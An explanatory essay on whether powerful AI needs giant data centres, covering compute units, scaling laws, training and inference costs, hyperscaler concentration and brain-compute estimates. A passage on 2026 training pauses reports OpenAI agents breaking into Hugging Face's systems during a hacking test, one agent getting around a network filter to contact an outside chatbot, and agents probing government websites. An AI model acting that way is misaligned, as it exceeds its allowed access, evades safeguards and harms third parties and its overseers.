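# Does powerful AI need giant data centres, and what does it mean that a few American internet companies own most of them?

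## What AI data centres do and how their capacity is counted

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. Like any data centre, it uses electricity and gives off a lot of heat, but it has different chips and is built on a larger scale. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle and cost roughly $32 billion in construction and computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, works out many of the public figures in this field from building permits, satellite images and financial filings, because the companies don't disclose much.

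There are two disputes about AI data centres. The first is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), here an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human, will at first need data centres of the largest size, or whether better ideas would let it run on modest hardware. The second is how to judge a country's strength in AI. The traditional measure of national computing strength is the TOP500, a twice-yearly list that ranks the fastest supercomputers, among those their owners submit, by their speed at solving a large set of linear equations (the Linpack benchmark). But most AI capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, both for their own services and for rent. By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.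 The scale and efficiency of a country's cloud companies may therefore be a better guide to its strength in AI than its place on the TOP500.

### What stands in the building

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which are gradually adjusted during training. To use the network, a computer multiplies its input by these numbers and adds up the results, billions of times. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it is designed to do varied tasks in quick succession. An AI chip is less flexible but can do a huge number of simple multiplications at once. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) sets four conditions for counting an unfamiliar chip as an AI chip. The chip must support the short number formats that AI uses, contain dedicated circuits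 for multiplying blocks of numbers, have very fast memory, and have been used to train at least one model in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

A chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data, so chipmakers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists this memory as the chip's most expensive component. Even so, a large model does not fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than a single Nvidia H100 can hold. Several chips have to share the model and constantly pass intermediate results to one another. During training, many such groups of chips also have to coordinate their changes to the parameters.

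The network is probably the least visible difference between an AI data centre and a room of ordinary servers. It matters because the chips in a training cluster work together more like a single machine, whereas a web server handles small requests and rarely depends on the servers around it. Epoch AI notes in its database of chip clusters that some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work requires, even when the chips are suitable.

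Engineers pack the chips tightly to keep the cables between them short. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in data centres without AI commonly draw about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it to large chillers. Some sites then release the heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, while others blow outside air over the chillers' coils, which uses much less water. Diesel generators usually provide backup during power cuts.

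All this equipment adds to the electricity a site needs. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, multiplies the power of the chips by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by another 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. The second factor is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity divided by what reaches the computers. An H100 with a maximum draw of 700 watts therefore needs nearly 1,400 watts at the site. Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it required about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, which is close to the H100 figure.

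### The units

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The computation needed to train a model is an amount, like litres, and is measured in FLOP. A chip's speed is a rate, like litres per second, and is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 can deliver at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All of Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, could reach 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 200 exaflop/s (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

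These figures mean little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. More bits represent numbers more exactly but require more storage and computation. As a rough rule, a chip's speed doubles when the precision halves. According to Epoch AI, developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, and have little room to go lower. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. The figures just given for the H100 and Colossus are for 16 bits, so comparing them with a physics laboratory's 64-bit score does not show which machine is faster.

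Utilisation is the share of a machine's specified peak arithmetic that it spends on useful work. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI. The rest is lost while chips wait for memory or for other chips.

The world's AI chips come in many models, so analysts often convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient, but it measures only peak arithmetic speed, and a chip that answers users' questions is often slowed by memory and by its links to other chips. An index that accounts for these limits shows faster recent growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 result that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out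 long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### What it costs to train a model and to use it

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That makes two FLOP per parameter:

Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

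Inference is the general name for running a trained model to produce output. Training does the same pass through the network and then a second pass backwards, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. Two plus four is six, so:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI uses this rule when a developer has published the size of a model and of its training data. "Mixture-of-experts" models send each token through only some of their parameters, so for them the rule should include only those active parameters. The rule also leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require.

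Epoch AI gives the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by the formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a single H100 running at its peak speed could perform in less than a second. The training run therefore used as much compute as roughly 47 billion such answers. The most popular AI products have around a billion users, who would reach that total after 47 answers each.

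A larger case shows why the buildings are so big. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI calls this the largest known training run. ("Known" is a real restriction, since developers often publish too little for an estimate.) Suppose that the run used 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s

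5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

One such chip would need about 40,000 years.

Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. On 100,000 chips, that comes to 102 days instead of 145. The two estimates agree only if the chips reached about 56% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range. Both rest on vague public statements by xAI, and the mismatch suggests that such numbers are imprecise, though still good enough to distinguish a run on a hundred thousand chips from one on a thousand.

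A laboratory can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, probably because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish first. Extending the run in the example to nine months would reduce the chips needed from 100,000 to about 53,000, which is still far more than a roomful.

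### Discovering, training and running

The run that produces a finished model is one of the smaller uses of a data centre by cost. Before that run, researchers test ideas on small models, generate artificial training data, check whether a promising method still works at a larger size, and train models they never release. In remarks included in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explained that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits months of computing to a single run.

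Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. These figures are based on investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter. The figures probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. One company in one year is limited evidence, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later had to publish their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final runs at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. Experiments keep the chips less busy than a final run does, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of actual FLOP than of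 spending.

Inference has meanwhile grown with the number of users. By 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives some reason to expect a rough balance. A developer can often use more computing in training to get a model that needs less to run, or train less and use more to run it, and the paper concludes that a laboratory free to make this trade should use comparable amounts for each.

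The claim that powerful AI "needs" giant data centres may mean that a laboratory needs them to discover how to build such a system, to train it once the method is known, or to run it once it exists. People tend to mix up these three claims, but evidence for one may not support the others.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, though its development as a whole, including experiments, likely used more. Looking only at the final run would suggest that the need for hardware was falling. If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from publications, rumours or the finished model's behaviour might repeat the result for a fraction of the price. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data. Followers should spend a larger share on final runs because they can skip experiments.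 MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and data from three companies with wide error bars settle little. The $5 billion may also overstate the price of discovery, because it is what a rich company chose to spend on experiments, and the minimum needed could be far lower.

The amount of hardware needed to run a system depends on how many copies one wants. A single copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B needs only a handful of chips, even if it took a giant data centre to train. At a utilisation of only 10% (inference tends to be less efficient than training), the 100,000 chips from the training example could produce about 12 million tokens per second from such a model. That is enough to run more than 100,000 copies at once at 100 tokens per second each, which is comparable to the workforce of a large company.

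## The case that the first powerful systems need the largest data centres

People argued about the hardware a first powerful AI would need long before anyone had built a cluster of 100,000 chips. Around 2010, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" refers to an AI that improves itself very fast) feared that a small group could build a human-like learning program on consumer graphics cards. The commenter reasoned that the recipe for a brain can't be very long, because the human genome fits into about 770 megabytes, and that a cluster of one petaflop/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the peak of a single H100 today) would cost $5 million to $20 million. Another commenter replied that a short recipe may take enormous computation to carry out, and the first conceded that the computing figure was too low.

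Tim Tyler, who wrote essays and made videos about machine intelligence, objected instead that small groups would lose to larger ones with money, training data and fast machines. He expected machine intelligence to begin as "server-side technology", running on a company's own computers while users connect from outside. He thought huge server farms would have the necessary power 5 to 10 years before desktop computers, and they had more direct access to data. He also expected their owners to rely on trade secrecy instead of patents, since nobody outside would see the code.

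His opponent, who wrote under the name wedrifid, first called the word "server" a red herring, and Tyler offered "large computer farm" instead. Wedrifid agreed that the first machine intelligence would run on a lot of hardware, but doubted that the hardware would be the deciding factor. Wedrifid thought it "highly improbable" that the crucial theoretical advance would arrive in a form where one or two orders of magnitude of computing power made the difference, and that funding and good colleagues probably mattered more.

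In reply, Tyler quoted a passage saying that more computer power makes the design problem easier, because researchers can search a larger space of programs and the programs they need to find can be less efficient. He linked the passage to a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), by Shane Legg, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Copies of the post don't contain the exact words Tyler quoted, but Legg makes both points in it.

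Legg's own conclusion, however, was closer to wedrifid's than to Tyler's. He thought that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Tyler himself had reported much the same view elsewhere. Tyler, in *How long before superintelligence?*, expected hardware comparable to the brain in supercomputers around 2010 and in desktops around 2020, but added that most researchers didn't regard hardware as the limiting factor. (Such estimates depend on how much computing a brain does, which is very uncertain.)

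Legg's numbers allow a rough check of Tyler's 5 to 10 years. A PC with two high-end graphics cards reached about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2009. The fastest supercomputer had passed that speed in 2002, so the desktop was about seven years behind, or somewhat more given the supercomputer's higher precision. The hardware gap is now far larger than the one Tyler had in mind. Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, and a good workstation may have one or two. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate a single chip would take 26 years to match the Colossus of 2025, though better methods could bring the same ability to a desktop much sooner.

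Later events also count against Legg's view that computing was no longer the issue, at least for the route AI took. The fastest machine on the TOP500 at the end of 2009 ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, it would have done about 4 × 10²² FLOP in nine months without interruption. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 in 2009, even with its complete design. Wedrifid could still answer that some better design, unknown then and perhaps now, would have fitted on the 2009 machine.

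An early test, the game of go, partly supports both sides. Tyler had recommended go as the best single measure of machine intelligence, and he reproduced a 1997 survey in which predictions for a world-champion program ranged from 2005 to 3000. It arrived in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Google owned DeepMind by then, so the winner did come from the owner of a huge server farm. But AlphaGo needed far less hardware than Google owned. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that they trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about a month, and that a version running on a single machine with eight GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

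### Training and the scaling laws

Wedrifid described using a supercomputer for research on factory scheduling. The program was expanded to use every processor available, although an old PC would have been enough for practically the same paper. This makes it hard to infer what AI needs from what AI companies buy, because researchers with a lot of hardware will use it whether or not it helps much. A better test is to keep the method fixed, vary the computing power and measure how much worse the results get with less of it.

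Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured the loss of each. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Over a very wide range, the loss fell along a smooth curve as the computing grew:

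L(C) ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute, used in the best way the researchers found, and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much, or roughly a million times.

If the loss starts at 2, for example, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 13.5% (e^(−2)). Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.78 and raises the probability to about 17%. The case for big data centres rests on the facts that this small gain is unusually reliable and that small differences in loss go with large differences in what a model can do.

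OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives evidence that developers can reliably predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. Before the full run finished, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. Few research investments come with such good forecasts, which helps explain why companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run.

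The formula of Kaplan and colleagues can't hold for ever, because it has the loss falling towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it trains on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed compute budget, a laboratory that trains a larger model must train it on less text. With the best split, the sum of the second and third terms is proportional to compute to the power −0.15 (the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28)), so ten times the compute reduces that sum by about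 30%.

The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from the original charts and estimated a floor of about 1.82, with different exponents. By their estimates, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the avoidable loss, which hardly changes the argument for large training runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues then used their result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two used nearly the same amount of compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher by the rule of six. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of less than 3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice examination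 questions, and Gopher scored 60%.

Chinchilla shows how much a small drop in loss can be worth. It also counts against the claim that only hardware matters, because the gain came from dividing the same computing budget better between model size and training data. A rival that relied on buying more chips would have spent heavily to match it. But once Hoffmann and colleagues had published the method, every laboratory could use it, and the one with the largest budget was ahead again.

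Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a general lesson from cases like this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. In the long run, those programs lost to more general methods that could use growing amounts of computation. Ideas matter in Sutton's account, but the most successful are those that keep improving as hardware grows more powerful. If he is right, the search for better ideas will still lead to large data centres, because the best ideas will be those that make good use of them.

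The scaling laws have two weaknesses as evidence about AGI. First, they describe how well a model predicts text, and no one knows which loss, if any, corresponds to doing most intellectual work as well as a skilled human. A model might approach the lowest possible loss and still fail at something essential. Second, they require more text as well as more compute. At about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40 trillion tokens, and a run a hundred times larger needs 400 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion. Laboratories have responded with generated text and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Both replace scarce text with more computation, so the shortage doesn't obviously help a laboratory with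 little hardware.

### How fast the largest runs have grown

Companies have acted as though they believed the scaling laws. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected the training compute of 123 notable systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with how fast ordinary chips improved, and about every six months afterwards, which only a rapid increase in spending can explain. In an Epoch AI update, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) found that this pace had continued up to spring 2024.

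Three of Epoch AI's estimates show the same pace:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 3 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 4.6-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 4-fold |

The largest training runs grew faster than the hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers rose about 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips grew 1.6-fold and each chip improved by a similar factor. Developers made up the difference in other ways, such as training for longer and using lower precision. Both have the limits already described, so they can't sustain the growth for ever. The growth of the largest runs should therefore slow towards that of the supercomputers, unless companies build even faster or join several sites together.

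Even so, training runs had a good deal of room to grow in 2024. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) looked at electricity, chip production, data and the delays inside very large clusters. They concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and there is no guarantee that anyone will pay for one.

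These growth rates bear on wedrifid's objection. Suppose that the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, that everyone knows the same methods, and that AGI becomes possible at a particular amount of training compute. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches that amount about 18 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth about three years after. A gap of one or two orders of magnitude therefore matters little to whether a modest laboratory can ever build such a system, but a great deal to who builds the first. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that everyone knows the same methods. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would cancel the leader's advantage if it had a method ten times as efficient and kept it secret for 18 months.

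### Experiments

A laboratory has to run experiments to find such a method, and these need computing too. This is part of the reason final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

Small experiments can answer some questions with little computing power, but the method that works best at small scale may not work best at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. The LSTM predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well, but did worse on later tokens, where more of the preceding text was useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the improvement in training methods since 2012 came from changes whose advantage grows with scale. A researcher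 with a few chips could have tested the same changes and seen little benefit.

This has become a practical matter because AI systems now do part of the research on AI. If they could do all of it, a laboratory might suddenly go from a thousand researchers to a million, with the same number of chips. In a research cluster of 100,000 chips, each researcher's share for experiments would fall from 100 chips to a tenth of a chip. Progress might then speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

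Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question. Let R be the rate of research, W the amount of thinking work and K the computing available for experiments, all set to 1 at the start and given equal weight:

R = (½ × W^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is above zero, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing. If it is below zero, there is a limit to how much extra thinking can help. As W becomes enormous, W^ρ vanishes and R approaches (½)^(1/ρ) times K. For ρ = −1 the limit is 2 times K, so an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would only double the speed. For ρ = −0.2 it is 32 times K, enough to compress decades of progress into a year or so. Nobody can measure ρ well, and a modest change in it makes the difference between these two outcomes.

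In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. They assembled data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model found that the two replace each other easily. They then fitted a second model, based on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of the best current models, and found that the two hardly replace each other at all. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. With so little data, a firmer answer was unlikely.

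Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, leans towards thinking that computing would not be a tight limit at first. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) he pointed out that better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments over time. These are good reasons to doubt a ceiling as low as 2. They are weaker against the concern that some findings only appear at large scale, because a laboratory still has to train a large model to observe one, however well it chooses its experiments.

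Computers now do some of the hunting for algorithms that Legg described. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a system in which language models propose changes to a program, computers test each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide, and it cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. Google has so much computing that 0.7% of it is a lot of chips, and a laboratory with a small cluster would gain proportionally less from the same discovery.

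The owner of the largest computing capacity is in a strong position under either view of ρ. If the ceiling is low, progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run, and if it is high, on how many artificial researchers it can run, which also takes chips.

### Numbers of copies

The number of chips that a workforce of AI agents needs is easy to estimate. Take a million agents that each produce 50 tokens per second, using a model with 10¹¹ active parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per token:

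2 × 10¹¹ × 50 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

An H100 at 30% utilisation supplies about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, so the million agents need about 33,000 chips. At 1,500 watts per chip, the site would draw about 50 megawatts. The agents run continuously, about four times the weekly hours of an office worker, so together they match the hours of about four million office workers.

That is a sixth of Colossus as it stood in March 2025. The example shows how much power a large data centre confers, since a company with a million chips could run 30 million such agents. But it also shows that quite a few companies and governments could run a million. If running the system were the only obstacle, the only advantage of owning one of the largest data centres would be the ability to run more copies.

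The estimate counts only arithmetic and is probably too low. While an agent works, the chips must also store a record of the text it has read and written. Suppose this takes 100 kilobytes per token and each agent keeps 100,000 tokens in view. Each record is then 10 gigabytes, and all the agents' records total 10 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the records alone would fill 125,000 chips. Engineers can compress the records, or move them to cheaper memory while an agent waits, but the number of chips needed may well be several times 33,000.

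A more important uncertainty is how much computing each agent's reasoning will take. Early versions of a new ability tend to use a lot of it. When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on a benchmark of visual puzzles. The foundation reported scores of 75.7% in a low-compute setting and 87.5% in one that used 172 times as much computing. If the first AGI needed a similar multiple to do its work, the million agents would need 5.7 million chips. Then only the owners of the most computing capacity could run a large workforce of them, at least until someone made the system more efficient.

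A laboratory that has just finished a large training run also has a large cluster free to run the trained model. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. With Grok 4's training compute and the agents in the example, which use 10¹³ FLOP/s each, the figure is about 1.6 million copies for a year, which is still more than the number of people who work in most research fields.

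If the first AGI takes an enormous training run, its developer will therefore have a large workforce of AGI agents within weeks, and can put them to work on the next system. A laboratory that found a way to train an AGI on a thousand chips would begin with a few tens of thousands of agents at most, and would have to rent or buy chips to run more while others tried to copy its method.

### GPT-5 and the training pauses of 2026

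OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was clearly the better model for most work, yet it probably needed a smaller training run, which seems to count against the view that larger runs are what matters. On a simple reading, the largest company in the field had found a way to train a better model with less computing power.

Epoch AI explained the decrease differently in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025). Laboratories had found that reinforcement learning after the main training gave unusually large gains for little compute, so improving a smaller model this way was then more worthwhile than training another very large one. The gains took little compute because the method was new and had not yet been scaled up much. OpenAI had already used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for its first reasoning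 model, o1, and a few more such increases would make this kind of training use as much compute as any other. On this account, GPT-5 came early in the scaling of reinforcement learning, so its lower training compute is little evidence of how much later models will need.

The hardware shortage may have influenced the choice. When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and had to delay the model's release to some paying users. OpenAI charged $150 per million tokens of GPT-4.5's output and $10 for GPT-5's. A company that must serve hundreds of millions of people has a strong reason to prefer the smaller model, even if a larger one would be somewhat more capable. Still, the episode weakens the claim, which some supporters of scaling used to make, that the model with the largest training run will always be the best, since for at least half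 a year it wasn't.

The events of 2026 raise a different objection, that something other than hardware now limits how fast AI develops. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

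A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that got around a network filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but had given no date by early October.

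In both cases OpenAI had enough chips for the runs but decided that it couldn't yet conduct them safely. So a large data centre is not sufficient for progress, and the ability to supervise and contain a system may become scarcer than chips. A company that learns to do this sooner could overtake one with more hardware.

But the pauses don't show that a small data centre would have been enough. The run that OpenAI held back longest in August was its largest, and the company restarted it as soon as it thought it could. At the growth rates above, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing is about 18 months behind, and a two-week pause by the leader closes very little of that gap. The open-ended pause of September could close more of it if it lasted, particularly if competitors with less capacity kept training.

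## The case that ideas matter more than hardware

A lead in chips matters little if somebody else finds a way to build powerful AI with far fewer of them. People who expect this usually point to the human brain, which has general intelligence and runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, uses about 70 times as much. They think a program built on the right principles could run on a small machine, and that we need today's data centres because nobody has found those principles yet.

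The brain runs a general intelligence on 20 watts, which proves that a small system can do so. It also learns on the same 20 watts, so a small system can in principle train one too. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design, and researchers may also find it hard to work out. A chip also works very differently from a brain, and may need far more power, memory or arithmetic to do the same job.

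### How much computing a brain does

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to do the brain's work. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its computations better than those of the rest of the brain. In 1998 he calculated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, up from 10¹³ in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. The method assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does.

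Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead counted the signals between nerve cells. These are short pulses, called spikes, which cross junctions called synapses. Carlsmith allowed for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, and for 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷, so estimates from this method alone can differ by a factor of 10,000.

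Other estimates are higher. In January 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the website Metaculus was that running an AGI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. For comparison, an H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s needed, at peak speed |
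|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Carlsmith's count of spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

One current chip could therefore equal anything from a hundred brains to a millionth of one, a 100-million-fold range. The leading AI supercomputers would need 20 years to grow by that factor at their recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

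Much of the disagreement is about how much computation to count for each spike. If 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses every second, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate comes to at least a million FLOP per spike, while Carlsmith allowed at most 100. The right figure depends on which of the many chemical and electrical events in a neuron matter for thinking, and nobody can settle that by looking at the cell.

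### Yudkowsky's objection to forecasts from the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks such figures are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an invented conversation with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow from that. Moravec was nearly right about the computers, which reached that speed in 2008.

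According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI's arrival depends on three things. One is the supply of computing power, which has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. Another is how fast people's understanding of intelligence improves, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power an AI needs at any given level of understanding, about which people know almost nothing. AGI therefore has no fixed hardware requirement. The better its builders understand what they are doing, the less computing power they need to train and run it, so a huge data centre may be necessary in one decade but not in a later one.

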